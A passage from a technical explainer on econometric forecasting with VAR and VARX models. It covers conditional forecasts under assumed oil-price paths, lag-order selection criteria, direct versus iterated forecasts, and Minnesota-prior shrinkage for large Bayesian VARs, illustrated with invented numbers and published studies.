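The mean is the combination of shocks that meets the condition with the smallest sum of squares, so it is the least unusual combination that does so. When there is only one condition, each shock is proportional to its usual effect on the restricted variable.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that oil-price surprises have two causes. A typical worldwide demand boom raises the oil price by 9 per cent and, by boosting a country's exports, raises its growth by 0.6 points. A typical supply disruption raises the oil price by 12 per cent and lowers the country's growth by 0.3 points. Together they give the oil price a standard deviation of √(81 + 144) = 15 per cent.

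The forecaster now assumes that oil will be 15 per cent dearer than the ordinary forecast. Here R is (9, 12), R′R is 225 and r is 15, so the shocks are

demand: 9 × 15/225 = 0.6

supply: 12 × 15/225 = 0.8

The growth forecast rises slightly, by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 points, because a boom is part of the likely explanation for expensive oil. The forecast's standard deviation barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.66, because we cannot tell from the oil price alone which of the two shocks occurred.

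Waggoner and Zha call an exact assumption like this a hard condition. A soft condition only keeps a variable within a range, such as an interest rate within 2 points of some path. They impose it by simulating many possible futures and keeping those that stay in the range.

An assumed future also contains some information about the coefficients, since it is more likely under some coefficients than others. For hard conditions, Waggoner and Zha therefore draw a future path that satisfies the condition, treat it as extra data when drawing new coefficients, and repeat the two steps thousands of times.

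They tried this on six monthly American series, using data up to December 1980 and setting the federal funds rate to its actual average in each year from 1981 to 1984. This was an ex post exercise, since nobody knew those rates in 1980. The forecasts were still poor when they fixed the coefficients at their best estimates without a prior. The model predicted a far deeper recession in 1982 than the 2.1 per cent fall in output that occurred, and its forecasts of inflation and unemployment were far off in all four years. Allowing for uncertainty about the coefficients widened and shifted the ranges, and most outcomes then fell inside or close to the 68 per cent range. One episode cannot establish how reliable the ranges are, but it shows that knowing the path of interest rates was not enough to forecast the early 1980s.

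### How this differs from fixing x in a VARX

If a VARX includes the current value of x, fixing next year's x often gives the same forecast for that year as conditioning in a joint VAR. In the country with two oil shocks, a regression of growth on the current oil price would have a coefficient of 0.12/15 = 0.008, and a 15 per cent rise would again add 0.12 points to growth.

The methods also differ when the assumption is about a later date. Suppose the forecaster in the original oil example assumes that oil will rise 10 points faster than expected in year two, and assumes nothing about year one. The table gives the changes from the ordinary forecast, using the separate oil equation with an error standard deviation of 15.

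| | Oil, year 1 | Oil, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARX, with only the second year's x changed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional forecast in the joint VAR | 2.75 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Oil-price rises tend to persist a little in this example, so a fast rise in the second year is more likely after one in the first. The joint VAR accounts for this.

An assumption about one variable can also change the forecasts of other variables for earlier periods. Doan and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the money supply will grow slowly between 12 and 18 months from now. If slow money growth has tended to follow surprise rises in interest rates, interest rates will probably rise soon. A VARX with the money supply in x would miss this rise, because it has no equation that connects interest rates today to money growth next year.

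The method also helps when some data arrive late. Doan and colleagues describe a weekly model in which the Treasury bill rate is available daily but the money supply only after two weeks. Conditioning on the bill rates already observed gives a better estimate of the missing money figures.

### Why neither gives the effect of an intervention

Raising the growth forecast by 0.12 points is right for someone who learns that oil will be 15 per cent more expensive but does not know why. A government that expects a war to cut supply needs a different forecast, because only the supply shock then moves, by 15/12 = 1.25 standard deviations, and growth falls by about 0.38 points. If the whole rise came from demand, growth would increase by 1 point. The VARX coefficient of 0.008 has the same fault as the 0.12-point revision, since it gives the same change in growth whatever causes the price rise.

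The mistake can be more serious with interest rates. A central bank usually raises its rate when the economy is strong, so a model conditioned on a high rate may forecast the faster growth of a boom. Someone who read this as the effect of the high rate would conclude that tight money stimulates the economy. Moving the interest rate into x does not help, because the rate is not super exogenous.

Doan and colleagues warn that "no automatic causal interpretations" follow from models like theirs. They do suggest a variant in which only certain innovations, such as those in money and interest rates, may differ from zero, to find the most likely way for monetary policy to bring about low inflation. But because innovations in different variables are correlated, the answer can depend on which variable their common part is attributed to. Sims (1986) argued that any model used for making decisions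 needs identifying assumptions to forecast the effects of alternative choices.

### Four readings of the same oil price

In *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026) examine how much this matters in a large model. Their model has 19 lags and uses 37 quarterly American series from 1965 to 2025. They divide the innovations into ten structural shocks, which affect many series at once, and a separate disturbance for each series. The ten include shocks to demand, investment, monetary policy and the oil price.

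Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer took three oil-price paths from Kilian and colleagues and labeled them moderate, adverse and severe. All three begin with the same jump, and the price keeps rising for one more quarter in the adverse case and two in the severe one. They then forecast the American economy under four schemes. The schemes differ only in which shocks may depart from their usual distribution to produce the assumed oil price.

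| Scheme | What may depart from normal | Oil price shock needed at the start (standard deviations) | Largest effect on inflation (percentage points) | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-form | Everything | 1.8 to 1.9 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Higher at first |
| Structural | The ten structural shocks | 3.4 to 3.5 | About twice the reduced-form effect | Higher at first |
| Driving-shock | The oil price shock only | About 6 | Between the other two | Up to about 1 point lower when oil peaks |
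| Open-margin | The oil price shock and the separate disturbances | 2.4 to 2.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | At most 0.5 points either way |

The reduced-form scheme is Waggoner and Zha's method. As in the small case, it attributes the high oil price partly to a boom, and its forecast of output growth in the first quarters is higher than the unconditional forecast. This is an odd result for the largest disruption to oil supplies on record, but the model has no information about the war.

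With the driving-shock scheme, the oil price shock must account for the whole path, which fits a closed strait much better. In the severe case, inflation peaks at 5 per cent, about 2 points above the ordinary forecast. The central forecast for growth stays positive even in this case, though the chance of a contraction rises to more than one in four in the adverse and severe cases. The structural scheme gives still higher inflation, 5.7 per cent in the severe case, because its boom adds to the effect of expensive oil. Under that scheme, the Federal Reserve also raises its interest rate by 0.6 to 1.0 points more than in the ordinary forecast, compared with 0.15 to 0.26 points more when only the oil price shock may move.

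The size of the required shocks follows from the formula for a single condition. The oil price shock accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance of oil-price surprises, so a one-standard-deviation shock moves the price by √0.30 ≈ 0.55 of a typical surprise. The assumed jump is about 3.3 typical surprises. Under the reduced-form scheme, the oil price shock contributes its usual share of the jump, which requires a shock of 0.55 × 3.3 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations. To produce the whole jump by itself, the shock must be 3.3/0.55 = 6 standard deviations.

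Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer also measure how far each scenario departs from normal conditions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the assumed and usual distributions of the shocks. A single shock of δ standard deviations has a divergence of δ²/2. In the severe case the divergence is 11.2 for the reduced-form scheme and 45.7 for the driving-shock scheme, equivalent to single shocks of 4.7 and 9.6 standard deviations.

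A scheme with a low divergence is not necessarily the right one. In the severe case, the open-margin scheme scores 15.6, well below the structural scheme's 22.7, because it attributes much of the oil price to a disturbance specific to the oil-price series. This disturbance has no economic meaning and hardly affects other variables, so the forecasts for inflation and growth barely move. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer conclude that anyone who wants to interpret a scenario economically should rule out that explanation.

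The schemes also need different amounts of identification. The reduced-form forecast provably needs none, since it depends only on the lag coefficients and on the variances and covariances of the innovations. The structural forecast also needs the division between common and separate disturbances, but not the names of the ten shocks. The driving-shock forecast, which is the most relevant one for a war, needs a correctly identified oil price shock and is wrong if that identification is wrong.

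The size of all these effects is also doubtful, because a linear model assumes that a shock of 6 standard deviations has exactly six times the effect of a shock of one standard deviation, and its data contain few shocks that large, if any. Its coefficients are also fixed over more than five decades. *How Times Have Changed*, a 2026 study using a two-country model of the world economy, finds that a disruption to world oil supplies now affects American growth only one-twentieth as much as it would have in 1980. If this is even roughly right, a model estimated largely on older data could overstate the slowdown from a closed strait.

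Even the reduced-form scheme produces different forecasts in different models. Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables*, applied it to adverse and severe oil paths based on the same source, using a monthly VAR with 25 American series. In their severe case, monthly consumer-price inflation rises by up to 0.5 points, the probability of a recession rises by up to 5 points, and industrial production is about 0.1 per cent lower after a year. The interest rate hardly changes, whereas in Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer's reduced-form forecast it rises by 0.3 to 0.6 points and growth picks up at first. The two models differ in their variables, data frequency and treatment of volatility, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. For a war that cuts supply, the driving-shock forecast is the most relevant of the four, but a forecaster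 should publish the reduced-form forecast beside it to show how much the results depend on the assumed cause.

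## Choosing the number of lags

A VARX needs two lag lengths, p for the endogenous variables and s for the exogenous ones. Economic theory rarely determines either, so forecasters estimate them from the data. Too few lags leave out information that would improve the forecast, while too many add sampling error because there are more coefficients to estimate from the same data.

Suppose that inflation, measured as a deviation from its average, follows this equation (with invented numbers):

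πₜ = 0.5πₜ₋₁ + 0.2πₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Leaving out the second lag raises the error variance one quarter ahead by about 4 per cent, while estimating its coefficient from 100 observations raises the mean squared error by about 1 per cent, so the second lag is worth including. If the true coefficient were 0.05, leaving the lag out would raise the error variance by only 0.25 per cent, and the shorter model would forecast better. The two models would forecast equally well if the coefficient were about 0.1.

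An extra lag adds more estimation error in a VAR than in a single-variable autoregression, because it adds a coefficient for every endogenous variable to each equation. In Sims's six-variable system, with about 100 quarters of data, one more lag adds about 6 per cent to the mean squared error of each equation.

Using too few lags does more harm at longer horizons. A one-lag model of the series above would have a coefficient of 0.625, which implies that 15 per cent of a surprise remains after a year and 2 per cent after two years. The true figures are 25 and 8 per cent. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) shows that too few and too many lags have strongly asymmetric effects on impulse responses and long-run forecasts. Models with too few lags often understate the true dynamics, and their confidence intervals can be much too narrow.

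### Sims's test of four lags against eight

One way to choose is a likelihood-ratio test. The forecaster estimates the model with the shorter and the longer lag length and compares the determinants of the two residual covariance matrices. The determinant summarises the size of the errors in all the equations, and with a single equation it is just the error variance. The test statistic is

T × (log|Σ̂ short| − log|Σ̂ long|)

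where Σ̂ is the residual covariance matrix and T the number of observations. If the extra lags are useless, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra coefficient.

Sims tested four lags against eight, a difference of 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 coefficients. The test statistic was 166.09 for the United States and 142.53 for West Germany. Sims gave the significance levels as about 0.20 and 0.50, but recalculating them gives 0.10 and 0.52. The evidence against four lags in the American data is therefore stronger than Sims reported, though the test still does not reject them at the 5 per cent level.

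The result also depends on Sims's scaling of the test statistic by T minus the number of coefficients per equation, instead of by T. An American equation with eight lags has 50 coefficients (48 on the lags, a constant and a trend), so with about 100 quarters the adjustment roughly halves the statistic. The unadjusted test rejects far too often when there are half as many coefficients as observations, so the value of something like 330 that the usual formula would have given should not be taken as overwhelming evidence against four lags. Sims called the adjustment ad hoc and thought it debatable whether it made the test more reliable, so the test is weak support for four lags.

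### Information criteria

An information criterion scores each candidate model by its fit plus a penalty for its coefficients, and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest score. For a VARX with p lags of the k endogenous variables and s lags of the m exogenous ones, the score is

log|Σ̂(p,s)| + c × k(kp + ms)/T

The three common criteria differ only in c, which is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), log T in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, or Schwarz criterion) and 2 log log T in the Hannan-Quinn criterion, all with natural logarithms. Constants don't need to be counted, since every candidate model has them. All the candidates should be estimated on the same observations, so if the search goes up to eight lags, even the one-lag model should be estimated without the first eight quarters.

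With three endogenous variables, one more lag of all of them adds 3 × 3 = 9 coefficients. One more lag of a single exogenous variable adds three, one per equation, so its penalty is a third as large. The table shows how far the log determinant must fall to justify each extra lag when T is 100.

| Criterion | c | One more lag of the endogenous variables | One more lag of one exogenous variable | Equivalent significance level, endogenous lag |
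|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3.5% |
| Hannan-Quinn | 3.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| BIC | 4.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 | below 0.001% |

If the errors in the three equations are uncorrelated, a fall of 0.18 means the error variance in each drops by about 6 per cent. The last column presents the choice as a likelihood-ratio test of the nine extra coefficients. BIC selects an extra lag only when the evidence for it is extremely strong.

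The penalties differ because the criteria have different purposes. BIC is meant to find the true number of lags. If that number is finite and within the range searched, BIC will almost certainly pick it once the sample is large enough. Hannan-Quinn will too, with a lighter penalty. AIC is meant to find the model that best approximates the true process, which may have infinitely many lags. In samples of 16 or more observations, AIC never picks fewer lags than Hannan-Quinn, which never picks fewer than BIC.

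For Sims's American data, AIC would select eight lags over four if the unadjusted test statistic exceeded 2 × 144 = 288, and it probably did, since it was about 330. The thresholds for Hannan-Quinn and BIC are about 440 and 663, so both would have selected four lags.

### Separate lags for y and x

The exogenous variables may need more or fewer lags than the endogenous ones. A rise in the oil price can take several quarters to reach consumer prices, even if one lag of inflation and output is enough to describe how they affect each other. The number of lags may also differ between exogenous variables, since an interest rate announced today might affect the economy for years and the weather only this quarter.

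Suppose that in the three-equation model, a second lag of the oil price lowers the log determinant by 0.10, a second lag of the endogenous variables lowers it by 0.07, and both together lower it by 0.17. The AIC penalty is 0.06 for the oil lag and 0.18 for the endogenous lag, so AIC favors adding only the oil lag. A forecaster who requires a common lag length must add both or neither. Because the combined penalty of 0.24 exceeds the reduction of 0.17, the forecaster keeps one lag of everything and loses the useful oil lag.

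A common lag length can also be too long for the exogenous variables. With ten exogenous variables, each extra lag adds 30 coefficients and raises the AIC penalty by 0.60. If the endogenous variables need four lags and the exogenous variables need one, a common length of four adds 90 unnecessary coefficients.

The solution is to search over both orders. Nicholson and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which estimates every combination of p and s from zero up to a chosen maximum and keeps the one with the lowest score. With a maximum of 12 for each, that means 13 × 13 = 169 models, where a common length would need only 13. Least squares handles this easily in a small system. (In a large VARX the residual covariance matrix can break down and take AIC with it, which is one reason to use the shrinkage methods of the next section.)

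### How well the criteria work

The most useful simulations start from models that economists have used. Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, fitted models with two to ten lags to data from 11 published studies and treated each fitted model as the true one. For each of 180 combinations of model, true lag length and sample size, they generated 5,000 artificial data sets, chose the lag length by several methods and compared the resulting impulse responses with the true ones.

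For monthly VARs, AIC performed best. With 600 months of data, its mean squared error was 27 per cent lower than BIC's, because BIC kept choosing far too few lags. For quarterly VARs, the best criterion depended on the sample size. With 80 quarters, BIC's mean squared error was 55 per cent lower than AIC's and 33 per cent lower than Hannan-Quinn's. Above 120 quarters, Hannan-Quinn was best, though its advantage over AIC was at most 4 per cent. Likelihood-ratio tests that dropped one lag at a time did badly, especially in small samples.

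Finding the true number of lags was a poor guide to accuracy. With 240 months of data, all three criteria tended to select too few lags, yet the resulting models gave slightly more accurate impulse responses than models with the true number. Omitting some lags reduced sampling error by more than it added bias.

The published version, *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection For VAR Impulse Response Analysis* (2005), makes the same recommendations. They apply to impulse responses, and Ivanov and Kilian warn that the ranking may differ for forecasts, or if the true process has infinitely many lags, which could easily be the case in real economies.

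### Direct or iterated forecasts

The right number of lags also depends on whether the forecasts are iterated or direct. Iterating can compound a mistake in the model's dynamics. Direct regressions avoid this, but their coefficients are less precise. In theory, direct forecasts do better than iterated ones when the model has too few lags, and econometricians tended to favour them because short models are probably wrong.

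In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested this on 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002. They made pseudo out-of-sample forecasts from 1979 onward, choosing the lags again each month. They used models of single series and also fitted two-variable VARs to 2,000 randomly drawn pairs of series. The table gives the direct method's mean squared error divided by the iterated method's, averaged over the 4,000 forecast series in those pairs.

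| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Twelve lags | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| AIC | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

These are ratios of squared errors, so 1.15 corresponds to an RMSFE about 7 per cent higher. The iterated method was usually more accurate, and its advantage grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts did better on average only with BIC and only up to a year ahead, and by at most 3 per cent. But in about a tenth of the cases with BIC at horizons of six months or more, the direct method cut the mean squared error by more than a fifth.

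Prices, wages and money were the exception. In single-series models with four lags, direct forecasts of these 35 series a year ahead had a mean squared error 13 per cent lower on average than iterated forecasts. With twelve lags the advantage disappeared. Marcellino and colleagues found that many of these series have a large moving-average component, so the weight a forecast should place on past values declines slowly as they get older. If it declines by a tenth each month, 66 per cent remains after four months and 28 per cent after twelve. Four lags are then far too few. Direct regression partly compensates for the missing lags, but adding lags to the iterated model does so at least as well.

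The iterated method with lags chosen by AIC had the lowest or nearly the lowest average error at every horizon. This is the best evidence here for using AIC in monthly forecasting models. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann) likewise concluded that iterated forecasts do best in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better if the model's dynamics are wrong.

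Nicholson and colleagues cite Marcellino and colleagues in support of direct forecasts for large systems. Theory does support direct forecasts when the model is misspecified, but Marcellino and colleagues mostly found iterated forecasts to be more accurate. A better reason for Nicholson and colleagues to use direct forecasts is that a VARX cannot be iterated without a forecast of x.

### Choosing lags for a model that is slightly wrong

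If the model is exactly right, iterating is the better method. If it is wrong by a fixed amount, the direct method eventually becomes more accurate as the sample grows, because more data reduce the sampling error but not the bias. Neither case is much help to a forecaster with 150 quarters of data and a model that is only approximately right.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2026), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, study the case in between, which econometricians call local misspecification. In its simplest form the data follow

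yₜ = Fyₜ₋₁ + eₜ + (α/√T)(A₁eₜ₋₁ + A₂eₜ₋₂ + …)

The first two terms are an ordinary VAR(1), and the rest is what the model misses. α sets how wrong the model is. With α = 2 and 250 observations, the factor in front of the missing terms is 0.13. Dividing by √T makes these terms shrink as the sample grows. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the squared bias and the sampling variance at a similar size however large T becomes, so the calculation preserves the trade-off that forecasters face in real samples.

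Forecasters can use their criterion, PC, to choose the direct or iterated method, the amount of shrinkage and the number of lags together. PC is the in-sample mean squared error at the horizon of interest plus a penalty. The penalty is larger when the estimates are closer to those of the most flexible candidate, a direct regression with the maximum number of lags and no shrinkage, because they then also pick up more of its sampling error. For forecasts one period ahead without shrinkage, the penalty works much like AIC's. The forecaster calculates PC for every combination at each horizon and chooses the one with the lowest value, so the forecast for two quarters ahead may come from a different model than the forecast for six.

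This criterion is right on average but remains imprecise even with a very long sample, because the misspecification is about as large as the sampling error and so cannot be measured exactly.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide compared PC with the usual Bayesian approach, which picks the single model that makes the observed data most probable and uses it for every horizon. They simulated systems of 7 and 20 variables with 250 observations. When the VAR was correct, the Bayesian approach was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, mostly by modest amounts. They report that PC did much better when the VAR was misspecified. Their figures support this for seven variables, where PC was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. With 20 variables, it was more accurate in only 4 of 12, and in none of the six at two quarters ahead. PC therefore looks most useful for small systems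 and longer horizons.

A second criterion, IRFC, is used to make the same three choices for impulse responses, where the direct method is called local projection. González-Casasús and Schorfheide applied it to 1,000 data sets, each containing seven series drawn at random from a database of American quarterly data for 1984 to 2019. For responses six quarters ahead, IRFC selected six lags, the most allowed, in 88 per cent of the data sets for local projections and 62 per cent for iterated VARs. When it could also select the lags and shrinkage, it selected local projections in fewer than half of the data sets at horizons below eight quarters. Nobody knows the true responses in real data, so the exercise shows how much the choice varies between data sets, but not how often it was right.

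On the same 1,000 data sets, PC shrank the coefficients more than IRFC did under both methods. It selected fewer lags than IRFC for the direct method and more for the iterated method.

The oil example helps to explain why. Its direct regression for inflation two years ahead had coefficients of 0.12 on growth, 0.47 on inflation and 0.0144 on the oil price. A forecast uses all three, so an error in any of them makes it worse. The response of inflation to an inflation surprise two years earlier is only the 0.47 coefficient. Adding another lag of every variable gives the forecast more coefficients that can be wrong, while the response is still one coefficient. In a seven-variable system with six lags, a forecast of all the variables depends on 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 lag coefficients, while the responses at one horizon depend on only 49.

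In a local projection, the extra lags serve only as controls. Without shrinkage, one lag more than the underlying VAR needs is enough to remove the bias from local misspecification, and in large samples further lags do not raise the variance. In a forecasting model, however, every extra lag adds estimation error. González-Casasús and Schorfheide advise researchers not to choose an impulse-response model by its forecasting performance. Their criteria cover a VAR with one common lag length, so using them for a VARX would first require a penalty that treats p and s separately.

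## Shrinking the coefficients of large systems

Dropping a lag removes useful coefficients along with useless ones. In Sims's six-variable system, going from four lags to three removes 36 coefficients, even if six of them helped the forecast. Shrinkage keeps the coefficients but pulls each one toward a preset value, and pulls hardest where the data are least informative. It also lets forecasters use far more variables than least squares can handle.

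### How least squares breaks down

In *Large Bayesian VARs* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin forecast American employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate every month from 1971 to 2003. Each model had 13 lags, and they re-estimated it every month on the latest ten years of data, which gave at most 120 observations. Each equation has 3 × 13 + 1 = 40 coefficients with three variables, 92 with seven and 261 with 20. With 20 variables there are more coefficients than observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly and least squares has no unique solution.

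The forecasts become inaccurate well before that point. If the regressors behave like independent normal variables, estimating K coefficients from T observations multiplies the error variance of a one-period forecast by roughly T/(T − K). When K is small, this is close to the earlier rule of 1/T per coefficient. The factor is 1.5 for 40 coefficients and 4.3 for 92. In the actual forecasts, the seven-variable model's mean squared errors one month ahead were 5.6 to 7.6 times those of a random walk with drift, which predicts that each series will grow at its average rate. A year ahead, they were 21 to 47 times the random walk's, because iterating the forecasts compounds the errors in the coefficients.

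### The Minnesota prior

A forecaster who drops a lag in effect treats its coefficients as certain to be zero and assumes no knowledge of the others. In 1979, Robert Litterman, working in Minnesota, proposed a compromise that Estima's software manual describes as "fuzzy" restrictions. Each coefficient gets its own prior distribution, and together these distributions became known as the Minnesota prior.

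The prior is centred on a random walk with drift. In each equation, the coefficient on the variable's own first lag has a prior mean of 1, and the coefficients on all other lags have a prior mean of 0. This suits series that drift, such as the price level. For a series that returns quickly to its average, such as a growth rate, forecasters usually set the prior mean for the own first lag to 0 as well. Values in between are also possible, and *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) uses 0, 0.6 and 0.6 for the own first lags of three American series.

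The prior variances determine how far the data can move each coefficient from its centre. In the equation for variable i, they are

own lag ℓ: λ²/ℓ²

lag ℓ of another variable j: ϑ × (λ²/ℓ²) × (σᵢ²/σⱼ²)

The parameter λ sets the overall tightness. At λ = 0 the data have no influence, and at λ = ∞ the estimates equal those from least squares. Dividing by ℓ² makes the prior tighter on distant lags, which usually matter less than recent ones. A ϑ below 1 makes it tighter on lags of other variables than on the variable's own lags.

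The σ's adjust for units. Each is the typical size of a variable's errors in an autoregression on its own past. If a forecaster switches the interest rate from per cent to basis points, its values become 100 times as large and its coefficients in the other equations become one-hundredth as large. The ratio σᵢ²/σⱼ² shrinks the prior variance to match, which is why *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes the prior as unaffected by the units of measurement.

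*MACROCAST* (2026), which uses Bayesian VARs to generate training data for another forecasting model, sets λ = 0.10 and √ϑ = 0.5. With these settings, if σ were 0.3 for inflation and 0.6 for the growth of industrial production, the formula would give a prior standard deviation of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.025 for the first lag of production in the inflation equation.

The shrunk estimate is a weighted average of the least-squares estimate and the prior mean. The weight on least squares is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the prior standard deviation and s is the standard error of the least-squares estimate. This formula is exact only if the regressors are uncorrelated, but the general formula works in the same way. The estimates in the table are invented.

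| Coefficient in the inflation equation | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Least-squares estimate (standard error) | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, lag 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.80 |
| Inflation, lag 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.04 |
| Production, lag 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.02 |
| Production, lag 2 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.006 |

Shrinkage improves on least squares only when the true coefficient is close enough to zero. If the true coefficient on the first lag of production is 0.025, the shrunk estimate has a root mean squared error of 0.022, compared with 0.05 for least squares and 0.025 for leaving the variable out. If the true coefficient is 0.10, the error is 0.08 with shrinkage and 0.05 with least squares. The Minnesota prior therefore relies on most cross-effects in macroeconomic data being small.

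The prior is easy to apply because it is equivalent to adding artificial observations to the data. For the first row of the table, the forecaster adds an observation in which inflation is 0.3/0.10 = 3, its first lag is also 3, and everything else is zero. Only a coefficient of 1 on that lag fits the observation exactly. Least squares on the real and artificial observations together then gives the shrunk estimates. Bańbura and colleagues used this method, but their version requires ϑ = 1, so the prior is no tighter on other variables' lags than on a variable's own lags.

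### Coefficients on exogenous variables

The original prior covers lags of y but not x. One option is to treat the exogenous coefficients like the constant, which forecasters usually barely shrink. Bańbura and colleagues put effectively no prior on the constant, and *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) gives each constant a prior variance of 100. Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak likewise use a scale of 100 for the non-lag term in their model, compared with 1 for the first lag and 1/4 for the second.

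A loose prior is fine for a constant, a step dummy or the current oil price, because one or two free coefficients add little estimation error. It is a bad idea with many exogenous variables. A Canadian model with four endogenous variables, 20 American predictors and four lags of each has 16 endogenous and 80 exogenous lag coefficients in every equation. Leaving the 80 free would bring back the problem the prior was meant to solve.

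The natural alternative is to treat x like the other variables in y. Each coefficient then has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of ϑₓλ²/ℓ² × σᵢ²/σₓ², where the separate parameter ϑₓ lets the forecaster shrink the exogenous terms more or less than the rest. If the model includes the current value of x, ℓ needs to start at 1 for that term to avoid dividing by zero. *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks* (2025) uses a related prior by Sims and Zha, which also has a parameter for overall tightness, in a Bayesian VAR with exogenous variables.

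Forecasters can also move the exogenous variables x into the endogenous vector y and shrink the coefficients of the whole system. The prior then has to limit the feedback from y to x that a VARX rules out.

### From six variables to 131

Shrinkage is useful even in small systems. Bańbura and colleagues credit Litterman's *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions Five Years of Experience* (1985) with showing that it can improve forecasts from a VAR with as few as six variables. Doan and colleagues applied it to ten variables and got better forecasts than from a separate equation for each series. Their prior damped the variables' effects on one another, but the estimates still showed considerable interaction.

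For a model with 40 variables, however, Litterman supplemented the prior by excluding variables and treating some as exogenous, which left about ten in each equation. Economists widely took this to mean that shrinkage alone could not handle large systems.

Bańbura and colleagues found that a large model can forecast well if the prior becomes tighter as the model grows. They compared models of 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables. For each model, they chose the prior tightness, λ, that made it fit the 1960s data as closely as the three-variable model estimated by least squares, and used that λ for all the forecasts. The table gives mean squared errors divided by those of the random walk with drift.

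| Model | λ | Jobs, 1 month | Prices, 1 month | Fed funds, 1 month | Jobs, 12 months | Prices, 12 months | Fed funds, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, least squares, 13 lags | ∞ | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 2.59 |
| 3 variables, least squares, BIC lags | ∞ | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.56 | 1.59 |
| 7 variables, least squares, BIC lags | ∞ | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 1.62 |
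| 7 variables, shrinkage | 0.262 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 1.71 |
| 20 variables, shrinkage | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.48 |
| 131 variables, shrinkage | 0.035 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.93 |
| 131 variables, extra prior on sums | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The largest model has 1,704 coefficients per equation and still forecasts better than the small ones in most columns. Most of the gain comes with the first 20 variables, and Bańbura and colleagues conclude that forecasters need not use more. Part of the gain also reflects a weak baseline, a three-variable model with 13 lags and no shrinkage. Choosing the baseline's lags by BIC removes much of the difference. Compared with the BIC version, the 131-variable model lowers the RMSFE one month ahead by about 21 per cent for employment but only 5 per cent for prices.

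The last row adds a prior proposed by Doan and colleagues, which pulls the sum of a variable's own lag coefficients toward 1 and the sum of each other variable's lag coefficients toward 0. With this prior, the model forecasts that a series that has been at its average for a year will stay there. The prior greatly improved the year-ahead interest-rate forecasts, which had been much worse than a random walk's.

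Even such strong shrinkage keeps the useful information, because macroeconomic series tend to move together. If 100 series all carry the same signal, each can have a coefficient of 0.005 and together they contribute 0.5. The noise specific to each series largely cancels out. Factor models also use this shared movement, compressing many series into a few averages. When Bańbura and colleagues added one or three such factors to the small VAR, its one-month-ahead forecasts were less accurate than those of the 131-variable model for all three series.

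Later data support a more cautious version of the result. *Replication*, by the software company Aptech, uses American data up to January 2026 and reports that accuracy did not deteriorate between 3 and 68 variables. Accuracy did not improve either, but least squares could not have maintained it with that many variables.

### Choosing the tightness from the data

Matching the fit of a small model is a convenient way to set λ but has no deeper justification. Early users of the Minnesota prior tried several values and kept the one that had forecast best in the past. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, instead treated λ as another unknown to estimate. Their criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model and its prior together assign to the observed data:

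p(y | λ) = p(y₁ | λ) × p(y₂ | y₁, λ) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, λ)

Each factor is the model's density for one period's outcome, given only earlier data. A value of λ therefore scores well if it would have produced good one-period forecasts throughout the sample. A very loose prior scores badly because it spreads probability over extreme coefficients, and a very tight one scores badly because it suppresses real relationships.

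The right tightness for the prior can be estimated from many coefficients together, though not from any one alone. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has 100 cross-effects, each with a prior mean of zero, and that their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.05. If every true effect were zero, the estimates would have a root mean square of about 0.05. If it is 0.058 instead, the extra spread suggests that some effects are real, and the prior standard deviation that makes the data most probable is √(0.058² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.03.

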